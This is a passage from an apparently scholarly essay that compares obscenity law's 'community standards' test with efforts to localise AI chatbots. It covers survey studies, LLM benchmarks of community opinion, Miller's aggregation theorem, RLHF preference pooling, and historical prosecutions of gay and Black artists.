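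The respondents were students at one urban university who took part for extra credit. More than half said the questions made them uncomfortable, and almost 40 per cent said they were somewhat or very likely to be less than truthful when a question made them uncomfortable. They were also young, and older people tend to be stricter about pornography. Fix argues that people in a sample with a wider range of ages would agree with each other even less. That is plausible for a city, though he accepts that a small, homogeneous town might have a real consensus.

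### Showing residents the films

The most direct way to find out whether a community tolerates a film is to show it to people who live there. Linz, Donnerstein and colleagues (1991) did this in Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, for *Estimating Community Standards*. They randomly assigned residents to watch either sexual material from a criminal case or an ordinary control film. Most residents thought the material from the case stayed within what the average local adult tolerated. After watching, fewer residents thought the films appealed to a shameful or morbid interest in sex than had thought so before.

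Much of the team repeated the exercise in Memphis for the defence in another federal prosecution, and reported it in Linz, Donnerstein and colleagues (1995), *Discrepancies between the Legal Code and Community Standards for Sex and Violence*. The researchers asked the trial judge which area counted as the community, and whether the test was what residents accepted or what they tolerated. The judge would not settle either point, so they chose the five counties the jury would come from and asked about both acceptance and tolerance.

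The researchers telephoned 1,921 numbers and completed interviews with 496 adults, about half of whom refused to take part in a film study. Others dropped out on learning that the film might be X-rated, and many who agreed never came. In the end, 123 people took part and were paid $30 each. Seventy-five saw one of the three sex films in the case, 25 saw an hour of clips from violent "slasher" films that any video shop could rent out, and 23 saw an ordinary comedy-drama. Each person filled in a questionnaire about that type of material beforehand and about the film itself afterwards.

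| Percentage who said yes | Sex films, before | Sex films, after | Violent clips, before | Violent clips, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It is acceptable to me for adults to obtain this | 81 | 77 | 79 | 58 |
| The depictions are acceptable to me | 77 | 73 | 75 | 50 |
| My community tolerates adults obtaining this | 79 | 73 | 83 | 87 |
| My community tolerates the depictions | 77 | 71 | 83 | 83 |

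About three-quarters of the people who watched the films that prosecutors called obscene found them acceptable for adults. No prosecutor had objected to the violent clips. Acceptance of those clips fell sharply after people watched them, but viewers' estimates of the community's tolerance hardly changed.

Linz and colleagues write that the law is "wrong" about what the people of western Tennessee disapprove of. Their figures support this fairly well for the sex films. For the violent clips, they say they found no evidence of majority acceptance, which is true given the margin of error. But they also suggest that these films exceed community standards. That goes too far, because 58 per cent of viewers accepted adults obtaining the clips, half accepted the depictions, and the group had only 25 people.

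The paper's comparison between people's own views and what they think their community believes also has a flaw, which the researchers acknowledge. They asked people what was "acceptable" to them but what their community "tolerated". Many people tolerate things they do not accept, so the difference in wording may explain some of the gap between 50 and 83 per cent.

Another pair of questions used the same wording to ask people about themselves and about a neighbour. After the sex films, 19 per cent said the film appealed to an unhealthy, shameful or morbid interest in sex that they themselves might have, and 32 per cent said it would appeal to such an interest in a neighbour. People may have been shy about themselves or uncharitable about their neighbours. Either way, a juror's guess about other people can differ from what those people would report about themselves.

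The volunteers were also more tolerant than the public. In a separate telephone survey of 478 residents, 57 per cent said it was acceptable for adults to obtain such sexual material, compared with 81 per cent of the film group before viewing. The researchers used a statistical model to estimate the result if those who refused to watch any film had taken part. Estimated acceptance of the sex films was between 62 and 78 per cent under mild assumptions about how much the refusers differed, and between 40 and 100 per cent under the most extreme ones. Majority acceptance is therefore likely but not certain. The findings call for some caution because the defence paid for the work and one of its lawyers was a co-author, but the paper does report the unfavourable figures.

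### Misperceived norms

In Charlotte, many more people thought they should be allowed to see the films than thought the community tolerated them. This is a misperceived norm, a mistaken belief about what others in one's community think. Linz and colleagues blame the prosecutions and call the effect "prosecution-induced intolerance". In the two years before the study, the local press had covered several obscenity arrests and a trial that ended in guilty verdicts, and residents may have concluded that their neighbours wanted such things punished. People who wrongly think they are in the minority may then keep quiet, which leaves everyone else with the same false impression. If this is right, the courts help create the standard they ask juries to discover.

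The Memphis results only partly support this explanation. It fits the violent films, which stood on open shelves, had never led to a prosecution and were, most people thought, widely tolerated. It fits the sex films less well. Prosecutors had brought charges over those, as in Charlotte, yet 77 per cent of viewers accepted adults obtaining them and 73 per cent thought the community tolerated it. The Memphis case may have had less publicity than the Charlotte ones, or something else may have caused the Charlotte gap.

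An experiment on a different subject gives stronger evidence that people misread their neighbours. For *Misperceived Social Norms*, Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020) gathered 500 young married men in Riyadh, Saudi Arabia, in sessions with others from the same part of the city. At the time, husbands usually had the final say on whether their wives took jobs. In private, 87 per cent of the men agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home. About three-quarters of the participants underestimated how many others in their session agreed.

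The researchers then told a random half of the men the true figure for their session. Every man could choose either a gift card or signing his wife up with a job-matching service. Of the men told the true figure, 32 per cent chose the service, against 23 per cent of the others. A few months later, 16 per cent of the wives in the informed group had applied for a job outside the home, against 6 per cent in the other group. Some of these husbands had been holding back because they wrongly thought most of their neighbours would object.

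The two brides could live in a town like this, where most people would be happy to see them marry but assume their neighbours would not. If a developer asks what the town thinks, residents will give an honest but mistaken answer. A chatbot that steers the couple towards a quiet dinner on that basis enforces a rule few residents want. The chatbot may also reinforce the mistake, as the Charlotte prosecutions may have done, because residents who see it treat such weddings as improper have a new reason to think the town disapproves.

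### Why courts seldom use surveys

A private survey of people's own opinions would correct many such errors. American judges know this kind of evidence well from business disputes. *The Empirical Double Standard* (Levine and Chao, 2026) reviews published decisions in areas of law where the views of ordinary people matter. In trademark and false advertising cases, parties routinely survey consumers to show whether a label confuses them, and judges also admit surveys in patent and competition cases. Judges usually let the jury decide how much weight to give a flawed survey, and one appeals court noted that evidence need not be perfect to be admissible.

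Criminal courts are far less willing to accept opinion surveys. Levine and Chao found fewer than thirty obscenity cases that discussed them, and judges excluded the survey in most of those cases. In *People v. Nelson* (1980), however, an Illinois appeals court accepted interviews with 770 adults, most of whom found depictions of sex and nudity acceptable, as "strong evidence" of the community's standard. Massachusetts's highest court rejected a survey of 200 adults around Boston, partly because Boston might not represent the whole state. In a Georgia case against the magazine publisher Larry Flynt, 76 of 100 people surveyed said that standards on nudity and sex had become more accepting. The appeals court upheld the survey's exclusion because the respondents weren't asked about the eleven magazines in the case. One of the judges added that surveys about sex might confuse jurors, as political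 polls confuse voters.

Some of these objections are sound. A question about nudity in general reveals little about a particular film, and several courts have complained that people questioned by telephone cannot see what they are judging. The Memphis researchers showed people the films to answer that complaint, but their difficulties show the drawback of this method. Screenings let researchers ask about the film itself, but the people most willing to watch are a less representative sample than a telephone survey can reach with a vaguer question. A court that requires both a perfect sample and a perfect question will therefore never admit a survey.

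Researchers also cannot be sure which community to ask. *1989 pornography community standards* (1989) began with a survey of the island of Oahu. After the researchers presented their first results in court, the Hawaiian courts defined the community as the whole state.

In *Saliba v. State* (1985), an Indiana appeals court held that a relevant survey must ask what people think is acceptable in the community, not what they personally accept. The court was trying to stay close to the legal test, but people can misjudge their neighbours' views, and a larger sample does not help if most people are wrong in the same direction. In Riyadh, such a survey would have shown much less support for women working than there was, while a survey of people's own views would have been accurate.

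Levine and Chao reject three innocent explanations for the difference between civil and criminal courts. The first is that surveys matter less to criminal law, but obscenity law expressly refers to community standards, while patent law does not require community input at all. The second is that criminal cases need proof beyond reasonable doubt, but the defendant usually offers the survey and only has to raise a doubt. The third is money, but obscenity defendants have also paid experts for surveys designed for their own trials.

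Levine and Chao therefore suspect that the cause is judges' moral intuition. Judges feel they already know what is obscene or cruel, so they see no need to ask the public. They have no such intuition about whether shoppers will confuse two brands, so they welcome survey evidence. The same pattern appears in two other areas of criminal law. The Supreme Court has treated opinion polls as relevant only once, in *Atkins v. Virginia* (2002), when deciding which executions offend "evolving standards of decency". It has never relied on polls to decide which police searches violate an expectation of privacy that society thinks reasonable.

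The theory is plausible, but Levine and Chao reach it mainly by ruling out the alternatives, and they concede that differences between the courts they compared may partly explain the results. Most of the obscenity rulings come from state appeals courts, while many of the civil ones come from federal trial courts. The obscenity sample is also skewed, because a defendant whose survey persuades the jury is acquitted and has nothing to appeal. The published decisions therefore come mostly from trials in which the survey was excluded or failed to persuade the jury. Surveys may do better in criminal trials than these decisions suggest, but that would not explain why appeals judges so often uphold their exclusion.

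### Do language models guess better?

A language model might judge local opinion better than a juror, because it was trained on far more writing than any juror has read and its experience isn't limited to one neighbourhood and one circle of friends. *CommunityBench* (Lin and Wei, 2026) tested 17 models on 12,149 questions from 6,919 communities on Reddit, a website of discussion forums where members vote comments up or down. For each question, the model received a profile of a forum, a post from it and about four of the replies, and had to pick the reply its members liked best.

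The best model, DeepSeek-V3, picked a community's favourite answer 40 per cent of the time. GPT-4o scored 39 per cent, Grok-4 37 and the weakest model 30. Choosing at random among four replies would score about 25 per cent. The models' choices therefore reflected some information about these communities, but a system that relied on the best model would have been wrong more often than right.

The models were worse at predicting how opinion divides within a forum. When they had to estimate each reply's share of support, the best model put the most popular reply first only 35 per cent of the time. Lin and Wei also compared the predicted and actual order of the replies using Kendall's tau, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The best score was 0.17. DeepSeek-R1 came closest to the true shares on a measure of overall distance, but its ordering of the replies was close to random,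 at 0.01. A model can score fairly well on overall distance by giving every reply a similar share, but such estimates don't show whether a minority view has 10 per cent support or 40. Developers who report one accuracy figure for "local alignment" could hide this kind of failure.

The models did much better at the reverse task. Given a post, some replies and the forum's pattern of support for them, GPT-4o picked the right forum from a list of candidates 84 per cent of the time. This is probably easier than it sounds, because the subject of a post often reveals the forum. The result suggests that a model can recognise a community without being able to predict what its members prefer. A developer who sees a model mention the right festivals and use the right slang may overestimate its knowledge of the community.

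Accuracy fell in smaller forums. This matters for localisation because models have read the most about large communities, which least need a special version. Models did better with a forum's past conversations than with a summary of them, and better with a summary than with a bare description.

*SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) found similar weaknesses using surveys and experiments instead of Reddit votes. It combined 20 datasets on subjects from moral decisions to economic choices, and scored models on how well they predicted the spread of people's answers. The best model scored 40.8 out of 100. Models had particular trouble predicting the answers of specific demographic groups. The training that turns a raw model into a helpful assistant improved predictions where people largely agreed but worsened them where people were divided. Models may therefore be least reliable on divisive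 questions, which are the ones where developers most need a local answer.

These scores come from models released by 2025, and newer ones may well do better. The Reddit test's answer key is also uncertain, because Reddit publishes only a comment's upvotes minus its downvotes. A score of 5 could mean 10 votes against 5 or 100 against 95. Lin and Wei infer the likely totals from the share of upvotes that the whole post received. They estimate a comment's support as (a + U) / (a + b + U + D), where U and D are the inferred upvotes and downvotes, and a and b pull comments with few votes towards the post's average. This is a sensible way to handle missing data, but the result is still an estimate. People also upvote jokes and comments that appeared early, so a vote is not always a moral judgement.

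These results do not yet show whether models are better than jurors at judging what a community thinks. Lin and Wei's main results cover only models, with no human members guessing about their own forum, and the studies of jurors' abilities used different questions. People's guesses are biased towards their own opinions, and models' guesses towards opinions that were common in their training.

A model also learns mainly from what people are willing to write. If the men in Riyadh kept their support for working women to themselves, a model trained on their public posts would repeat their mistake about one another, and a more capable model could repeat it more faithfully. Local text is good evidence of what people will say in public, but developers have to ask people privately to find out what they think.

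One advantage of the model over the jury is that anyone with access can check its estimate, whereas the jury gives only a verdict. A developer can ask a model what share of a town accepts same-sex marriage, broken down by age, religion and district, and compare the answers with a confidential survey of residents. The comparison would show whether the model was following the town's opinion or a guess about it, though even accurate figures would leave open how to combine them into one standard.

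## Can many people's standards be combined into one?

Even a developer that knew exactly what every adult in a town finds acceptable would need an aggregation rule, a method for turning many individual standards into one community standard. The Supreme Court has never told jurors which rule to use. Brennan referred to the "average person" in *Roth*, but it is unclear how to average judgements about which films are acceptable.

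Alan Miller, whose account of *Hicklin* appears earlier, also works in social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups combine their members' views. He found that only one rule for combining views meets some basic requirements of fairness, and no court could use it.

### Miller's model and theorem

The model has a community of n members and a set W of every book, film and picture that anyone has made or could make. Member i's standard, Jᵢ, is the set of works that member i condemns as obscene. Members can condemn works for any reason, but nobody may condemn all of them. The community's standard cannot include every work either, because a community that bans all expression has no freedom of speech. An aggregation rule f combines the members' standards into the community's standard, f(J₁, …, Jₙ).

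Miller wants the rule to satisfy four axioms:

| Axiom | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Homogeneity | If all members have the same standard, it is the community standard | If J₁ = … = Jₙ = J, then f(J₁, …, Jₙ) = J |
| Responsiveness | If no member becomes stricter about any work, neither does the community | If Kᵢ ⊆ Jᵢ for every i, then f(K₁, …, Kₙ) ⊆ f(J₁, …, Jₙ) |
| Anonymity | It does not matter which member holds which standard | f(J₂, J₁, J₃, …, Jₙ) = f(J₁, J₂, J₃, …, Jₙ), and so on for any reordering |
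| Neutrality | If every member swaps their verdicts on two works, the community's verdicts on them swap too | f(φ(J₁), …, φ(Jₙ)) = φ(f(J₁, …, Jₙ)) for any such swap φ |

He proves that only the unanimity rule satisfies all four axioms. Under this rule, f(J₁, …, Jₙ) = J₁ ∩ … ∩ Jₙ, so the community condemns a work only if every member does. *Community Standards* (Miller, 2013) contains an earlier version of the theorem for a finite list of works. In that version, any rule that satisfies the axioms must give the same result as the unanimity rule whenever each member tolerates at least n works.

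### Why majority rule can condemn everything

Imagine that all works fall into three classes of equal size, and that each of three residents tolerates only one class.

| | Comedies | Romances | War stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | tolerates | condemns | condemns |
| Ben | condemns | tolerates | condemns |
| Carla | condemns | condemns | tolerates |
| Majority | condemns | condemns | condemns |

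Each resident would leave a third of all works alone, but majority rule bans everything. Requiring a larger majority does not solve the problem. With 100 residents and 100 classes of work, each tolerated by a different resident, 99 people condemn any given work, so a town that required 99 votes for a ban would still ban everything. In general, with n residents and n classes, n − 1 residents condemn each work, so any threshold below n can fail.

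Miller's proof uses the same kind of example. It starts with any work that Ann tolerates. Everyone could become stricter until each member tolerated an equal share of works, with no overlap between shares and this work still in Ann's. The members' positions would then be symmetric, so anonymity and neutrality would require the rule to allow all the shares or condemn them all. Homogeneity and responsiveness already make it condemn whatever every member condemns. If it also condemned the shares, it would allow nothing, so it has to allow them. The members' original standards were more tolerant, so responsiveness requires the rule to allow the work under those as well.

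Miller's conclusion that the community standards courts have in mind "do not, and cannot, exist" is too strong. The theorem shows that only unanimity satisfies the four axioms for every possible combination of opinions. Another rule could still work well enough for the opinions people actually hold. In a real town, for example, nearly everyone tolerates cookery books, so majority rule would not ban everything.

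But majority voting can also go wrong with ordinary opinions. Suppose Ann thinks a film both appeals to prurient interest and is patently offensive, Ben thinks it is only prurient, and Carla thinks it is only offensive. Two of the three agree on each part of the obscenity test, so a majority vote on each part finds the film obscene, although only Ann thinks it meets both. Legal theorists call this the doctrinal paradox. Miller proved in 2013 that if a community decides prurience, offensiveness and obscenity separately, and its answers must always be consistent, then homogeneity and anonymity are enough to rule out every voting rule except unanimity.

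### Whom unanimity protects

The unanimity rule would end most obscenity prosecutions, since a defendant who lived in the community could block a conviction just by tolerating the film. It is also the safest rule for a minority that wants to speak. If a chatbot could refuse only what everyone in the community objected to, the two brides' approval would be enough to stop it from refusing to help with weddings like theirs, however many neighbours disapproved.

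Everyone else has the same veto. If a neighbour asks the chatbot for a leaflet urging shops to turn the couple away, the chatbot must write it if even one resident, perhaps only the neighbour, finds it acceptable. Anonymity prevents the rule from giving the couple's objection extra weight, and neutrality prevents it from considering whom the leaflet concerns. The rule can distinguish the leaflet from a seed catalogue only by which residents condemn each.

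This result depends on assuming that a community must allow something but need not ban anything. If every standard instead had to ban something and could ban everything, the same proof would show that any one resident could have a work banned. Miller's assumption suits a law about free speech, but it is less obviously right for a chatbot, which can hurt people by what it writes as well as by what it refuses to write.

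### Which axiom should a defender of majority rule give up?

Giving up the homogeneity axiom does not help. Miller's examples of rules that violate only that axiom are even more permissive than unanimity, and one of them never bans anything.

Without responsiveness, a town could ban whatever the majority rejects. If that would ban everything, it could instead ban only what everyone rejects. With Ann, Ben and Carla's original opinions, this rule allows all three classes. But if Ann comes to accept romances as well as comedies, a majority tolerates romances, so the town follows the majority again and bans comedies and war stories. Someone who sells war stories would become a criminal because Ann grew more tolerant of romances, and the conviction would be hard to justify to that seller.

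Giving up anonymity means some people's opinions count for more. Miller's example is a rule that allows anything that a majority or the president tolerates. A town could give more weight to the people a work demeans, but it could also favor the clergy or the longest-established families.

That leaves neutrality. Miller's example of a rule that violates it is one that follows the majority but always allows the Bible. American law does something similar, though the rule sounds arbitrary. Whatever a jury thinks of them, the law protects works of serious value and works that show none of the sexual conduct defined by state law. Even if a community condemned everything else, people would still have plenty to read. Miller replies that "obscene" means much worse than average, and that not all works can be worse than average. This does not answer the point, because every hard-core film could be worse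 than the average of all works, including protected ones.

A rule can also weaken neutrality if people agree on how to order works along a scale. In *The Limits of Tolerance*, Miller (2025) studied standards that are ranges on a line. In the simplest case, three residents accept films up to levels 2, 5 and 9 of explicitness. The median rule sets the town's limit at 5, and two of the three residents accept everything up to that level. The median also resists exaggeration. If the strictest resident claims to accept nothing above 0, the average limit falls from about 5.3 to 4.7, but the median stays at 5.

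It is hard to find the right scale. Boyce, a legal scholar quoted in Miller's work on obscenity, denies that tolerance has a single dimension. Fix's students, giving their own views, rated an image of two men having sex well below one of two women. If the scale measured only explicitness, the median rule would have to treat equally explicit images alike. But if residents ordered works by their distance from ordinary family life, the image of the men might move up the scale, and the prejudice would be built into the rule before anyone voted.

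Neutrality is still the best axiom for a majoritarian to give up, because courts already depart from it and a rule must depart from it to take account of whom a work concerns. Without neutrality, somebody has to choose the protected works or the scale, and the majority cannot make that choice alone if the purpose is to limit what it can do.

### How training on pooled ratings combines standards

AI developers rarely choose an aggregation rule explicitly, but reinforcement learning from human feedback contains one. The developer fits a reward score r to raters' pooled choices between pairs of answers. Under the standard formula, the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that a rater prefers answer y to answer z is 1 / (1 + e^−(r(y) − r(z))). The developer then trains the AI system to give answers with high scores, usually with a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour.

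In an invented town, 80 of 100 raters want a chatbot to steer two brides towards a quiet dinner, and 20 want it to help with their wedding as it would for anyone. The dinner answer's fitted score is higher by ln(80/20), or about 1.39. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for the fully trained model, in which each answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability times e^(βr), where r is the answer's fitted score and β is the strength of training. Training therefore multiplies the odds of the dinner answer over the wedding answer by 4^β.

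| Strength of training (β) | Odds of the dinner answer multiplied by | Share of couples who get ordinary help, if it began at 50% | The same, if it began at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50% | 90% |
| 1 | 4 | 20% | 69% |
| 2 | 16 | 6% | 36% |
| 5 | 1,024 | 0.1% | 0.9% |

With light training, the outcome depends heavily on the model's original habits, while strong training makes the minority's preferred answer almost disappear, even though a fifth of the raters chose it. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, call the extreme case preference collapse. If 51 per cent of raters prefer one answer and the developer maximises the reward with no penalty, the model always gives that answer, even if the reward represents the raters' preferences perfectly. Xiao and colleagues propose a different penalty that would make the model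 give each answer in proportion to the share of raters who prefer it, a form of distributional pluralism.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that, in the ideal case of unlimited data, the fitted score ranks more than two answers by a voting rule called the Borda count. An answer's Borda count is the share of raters who prefer it to another answer, averaged over all the other answers. This rule can favour a compromise. Suppose a third answer helps with the wedding but warns that some relatives may object. The majority ranks the dinner first, the warning second and ordinary help last, while the minority ranks the warning first, ordinary help second and the dinner last. With an 80–20 split, the dinner scores 80 per cent and the warning 60. With a 60–40 split, the dinner scores 60 and the warning 70, so the compromise wins.

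In this example the majority gets its first choice once it exceeds two-thirds. Lin and Brown (2026), in *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, proved more generally that if one group supplies a large enough share of the data, the pooled score ranks every outcome as that group does. By their formula, 80 per cent is always enough when there are four answers or fewer. They also found that pooling preserves standards that everyone shares. In their tests with simulated robots, one group supplied ten times as much data as the others. The fitted score rewarded that group's preferred behaviour too much, but it still penalised behaviour that all the groups considered unsafe.

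Ratings also don't record how much an answer matters to people. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-advice chatbot whose users are mostly well off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students. If 80 users each gain 1 point when the chatbot leaves the grants out, and 20 users each lose 10, the group loses 120 points overall, but the comparisons record only that 80 people preferred the answer without them.

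Halpern and colleagues note that some developers keep only the majority's choice in each comparison before fitting the score. If a fifth of people disagree with the majority, their choice disappears from the data.

In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model on film reviews, using preferences from a majority that wanted positive reviews and a minority that wanted short ones. The trained model's reviews were very positive but not short, so they met only the majority's preference.

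*Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) compared several reward models with survey answers and found that the models consistently favoured some social groups' opinions over others'. But how closely a model matched people's opinions depended more on the model than on the people's social group. A company that starts from an existing model may therefore import leanings that no group in the town holds.

### What people prefer and what models offer

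Raters can choose only among the answers they see, and a model usually writes those answers. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), most of them at Meta, tested how much this matters in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*. They surveyed about 15,000 people, using nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants saw 20 of 60 everyday requests, such as for travel tips or writing help, and chose among four answers to each. One was a language model's default answer. The researchers selected the other three so that two expressed opposing values and one was balanced.

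The main analysis used two contrasts from the World Values Survey. One sets secular values against traditional and religious ones, and the other sets personal autonomy against economic and physical security. In every country, preferences clustered around the balanced answers, but substantial numbers of people favoured each of the four combinations of values.

The researchers then gave the same requests to 21 leading models of the time. In English, nearly all the models' answers leaned towards secular values and autonomy, and they matched only 41 per cent of people's preferences. This tendency was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models' answers shifted towards traditional and security values. When a model wrote four answers to the same request, the four usually included no traditional option, and often none that stressed security.

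The 41 per cent figure is approximate. Another language model classified the answers, and its labels matched the researchers' 80 to 91 per cent of the time. The main analysis also left out choices of the default answer. The gap is still large enough to support Tang's complaint that global models carry particular values. But people within each country differed so much that the results give little support for a single national standard.

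The study also suggests that many developers who collect local ratings will not learn even the majority's standard. When Zhang and colleagues trained models on answers generated in the usual way, the models barely moved towards any of the four sets of values. When they asked one model for four answers "that represent diverse values", fine-tuned models beat the originals in about 70 to 90 per cent of comparisons on the chosen value. In a hostile town, the usual method might protect the brides by accident, because raters would seldom see an answer that discouraged the wedding. Asking for diverse answers would let the model learn what the 80 per cent want.

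## Did local obscenity standards fall harder on minorities?

A test based on what the average person finds offensive gives a minority little protection if the average person finds the minority itself offensive. American obscenity law produced clear examples of this, but also cases in which judges and jurors protected work they disliked. The main ones are:

| Material | What officials or accusers did | Who decided | How it ended |
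|---|---|---|---|
| *ONE*, a gay magazine, Los Angeles | Post Office refused to deliver an issue | Postal officials, then federal judges | Supreme Court sided with the magazine, 1958 |
| Three magazines with pictures of men, Washington | Post Office refused to deliver them | Postal officials, then federal judges | Supreme Court sided with the publisher, 1962 |
| Film of a man and a woman, Salt Lake City | Charged the cinema's operator | A jury | Utah Supreme Court upheld the conviction, 1977 |
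| 2 Live Crew's album, Florida | Sheriff threatened sellers, and the record label sued | A federal judge | Judge found it obscene, 1990; appeals court reversed, 1992 |
| The same album | Charged a record seller | A jury | Conviction, 1990 |
| 2 Live Crew's concert, Florida | Charged the performers | A jury | Acquittal, 1990 |
| Robert Mapplethorpe's photographs, Cincinnati | Charged a gallery and its director | A jury | Acquittal, 1990 |
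| *Gender Queer* and *A Court of Mist and Fury*, Virginia | Asked a court to declare the books obscene | A judge | Dismissal, 2022 |

Juries decided only four of these cases and convicted in two, so the famous cases reveal more about officials and judges than about jurors.

### *ONE* and the "great majority"

In *Obscenity, Morality, and the First Amendment*, the law professor Carlos Ball tells the history of *ONE*, a magazine that a small group in Los Angeles launched in January 1953 to argue for the equality of gay people. That August, local postal officials held back an issue whose cover read "Homosexual Marriage?" and released it three weeks later, after officials in Washington cleared it. The editors then asked their unpaid lawyer, Eric Julber, to check everything before publication.

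When readers complained that the magazine was too tame, Julber explained his rules in the October 1954 issue. A contributor could write "John was my friend for a year" but not "That night we made mad love", and characters in stories could not hold hands. Julber warned that censors would object to material about two men that they would accept about a man and a woman, and that they were somewhat easier on lesbians than on gay men. Some sixty years later, Fix's students ranked sexual images of men and women in the same order.

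The Post Office refused to deliver about 600 copies of the issue containing these rules. It objected to an advertisement for a Swiss gay magazine, a comic poem about British aristocrats and men seeking sex in public toilets, and a short story. In the story, a young woman turns down a marriage proposal to stay with the older woman she loves. Their physical contact includes knees pressed together in a car and a touch on the temple.

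A federal appeals court called the story "cheap pornography calculated to promote lesbianism". It held that social standards are "fixed by and for the great majority", not for a "hardened or weakened minority". The story contained no explicit sex, and Ball argues that the court found it obscene because it presented a lesbian relationship as a good choice. In *ONE, Inc. v. Olesen* (1958), the Supreme Court unanimously reversed the decision in a single sentence that cited *Roth* and gave no reasons.

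### Whose reaction counts?

Lynn Womack, a former philosophy professor, published magazines of muscular, nearly naked men. He presented them as bodybuilding magazines, but most of his readers were gay. In 1960, the Post Office refused to deliver 405 copies.

The average person's standard was a problem for the government here, because the average person was unlikely to find the pictures arousing. The Post Office's hearing officer instead asked whether they would arouse "the male homosexual", decided that they would, and declared them obscene. An appeals court agreed. The judges in *ONE* had refused to consider what gay readers found acceptable, but those in Womack's case relied on what gay readers found arousing. A minority treated this way can lose under either standard. The Supreme Court later allowed juries to judge prurient interest by the reactions of a "deviant sexual group" when a work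 was aimed at one.

In *Manual Enterprises v. Day* (1962), the Supreme Court ruled for Womack without agreeing on a reason. Justice John Marshall Harlan, joined only by Justice Stewart, wrote that material is obscene only if it is both patently offensive and prurient. He called the magazines "dismally unpleasant, uncouth, and tawdry" and their readers "unfortunate", but he found the pictures no more objectionable than many pictures of naked women that society tolerated. Three others ruled for Womack on the narrower ground that the law did not let the Post Office block obscene mail in this way.

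The government had argued that it could treat gay material more strictly because gay sex was illegal. Harlan rejected that argument by asking how people would react to similar pictures of women. This comparison separated dislike of nudity from dislike of gay men, though he shared some of that dislike.

### Why the magazines won

Ball attributes both victories to judges' growing doubts that morality could justify censorship, a change he calls the "demoralization" of obscenity law. Nineteenth-century courts assumed that the state could ban whatever corrupted public morals. By the time of *Roth*, the Supreme Court was asking whether a work had social value. In *Kingsley Pictures v. Regents* (1959), it overturned New York's refusal to license a film of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. The state had objected that the film presented adultery as acceptable, but the Court held that the First Amendment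 protects unconventional moral opinions.

Gay readers benefited greatly from this change. By 1965, magazines like Womack's were selling more than 750,000 copies a month, and Ball cites historians who credit the magazines with showing isolated men that others shared their feelings. Courts later applied similar reasoning to gay student groups. In 1974, a federal appeals court ruled that the University of New Hampshire had to let one hold social events, although the judges thought its values were "far beyond the pale" of the wider community's.

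Since the Court gave no reasons in *ONE*, Ball has to infer them. He acknowledges that the justices may have become more suspicious of all restrictions on speech, but thinks this less likely because their boldest free speech decisions came several years later. Either way, the magazine could hardly have won if the justices had deferred to public opinion on homosexuality. Two leading commentators of the time wrote that *ONE* could scarcely be said to meet the average American's standards.

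### Los Angeles: punishment without conviction

Police kept bringing obscenity charges over gay works even after losing in court. *The Clearly Obscene and the Queerly Obscene* (2008), a history of mid-century Los Angeles, notes that the case law alone might suggest gay works won more often than they lost. But it argues that the constant charges did harm whatever the verdict, because they taught the public to equate homosexuality with obscenity. Authorities treated gay works as obscene however little sex they showed, from physique magazines to Kenneth Anger's avant-garde films. They also policed disreputable straight films and publications as cover for breaking up gay gathering places.

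Ball cites similar evidence from beyond the city. According to the historian David Johnson, almost all the publishers and photographers connected with physique magazines faced arrest and trial at some point. Police also arrested some buyers. Womack was convicted on 29 counts of mailing obscene photographs two years before his Supreme Court victory, and he spent 18 months in a hospital instead of prison. In 1963, another appeals court upheld the convictions of a married couple who ran a club whose male members exchanged nude photographs.

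An arrest could ruin someone even if it ended in acquittal. President Eisenhower's 1953 order made "sexual perversion" a ground for dismissing federal employees. Many of *ONE*'s subscribers paid extra for sealed envelopes. The risk of exposure gave people a strong reason to plead guilty quietly or to stop buying.

### Choosing the community in Salt Lake City

James Piepenburg ran a cinema in Salt Lake City and was convicted of showing an obscene film of a man and a woman having sex. In *Salt Lake City v. Piepenburg*, Chief Justice Ellett (1977) upheld the conviction. He was furious that the US Supreme Court protected works of serious value and that some state judges followed it. He wrote that only "depraved, mentally deficient, mind-warped queers" should make that argument, and that judges who did so should resign or be removed.

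The case is weak evidence that juries treated gay films more harshly, since the film was heterosexual and Piepenburg had waived any defence of artistic value. Two other justices agreed only with the result, and one of them wrote that judges should not apply their own views on pornography. But *Miller* relied on appeals courts to correct local prejudice, and in this case the chief justice expressed that prejudice himself. The Utah Supreme Court reaffirmed the decision the following year in *State v. Haig*.

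The way prosecutors chose the jury reveals more about community standards. According to Justice Maughan's dissent, Robert Hansen, Utah's deputy attorney general, had his staff telephone Mormon bishops and neighbours to find out about potential jurors. They asked whether one woman lived alone and "partied a lot", and whether a man went to church. Two jurors learned of the inquiries and told the trial judge. During the trial, Hansen told a television station that five jurors were probably on his side. Four of the eight jurors had also read articles from the church-sponsored newspaper's campaign against pornography.

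Ellett called the vetting "a smart move" and suggested that a good defence lawyer would have made inquiries among "pimps, prostitutes, homosexuals, and other members of the pornographic community". As he said, lawyers on both sides try to pick sympathetic jurors. But in an obscenity trial, the jurors also decide what the community's standard is. If prosecutors can identify and remove people who don't go to church, the jury will apply the standards of the average churchgoer instead of the "average person", and jurors may fear that their neighbours will hold an acquittal against them.

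### 2 Live Crew

The best-known obscenity case involving race concerned *As Nasty As They Wanna Be*, a 1989 album by 2 Live Crew, a Black rap group from Miami. The album was extremely explicit and sold more than a million copies. In early 1990, a deputy of Broward County sheriff Nick Navarro bought a copy and took it to a county judge, who found probable cause to think it obscene. Deputies then showed the judge's order to record shops and warned them that they could be arrested for selling the album. Within days, shops throughout the county had stopped selling it.

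The group and its label sued, and Judge Jose Gonzalez heard *Skyywalker Records v. Navarro* (1990) without a jury. He held that the sheriff had violated the First Amendment by frightening shops into withdrawing the album before any court had properly ruled on it. But he also found the album obscene. He defined the community as Palm Beach, Broward and Dade counties, and relied on his own knowledge of the area to judge its standards.

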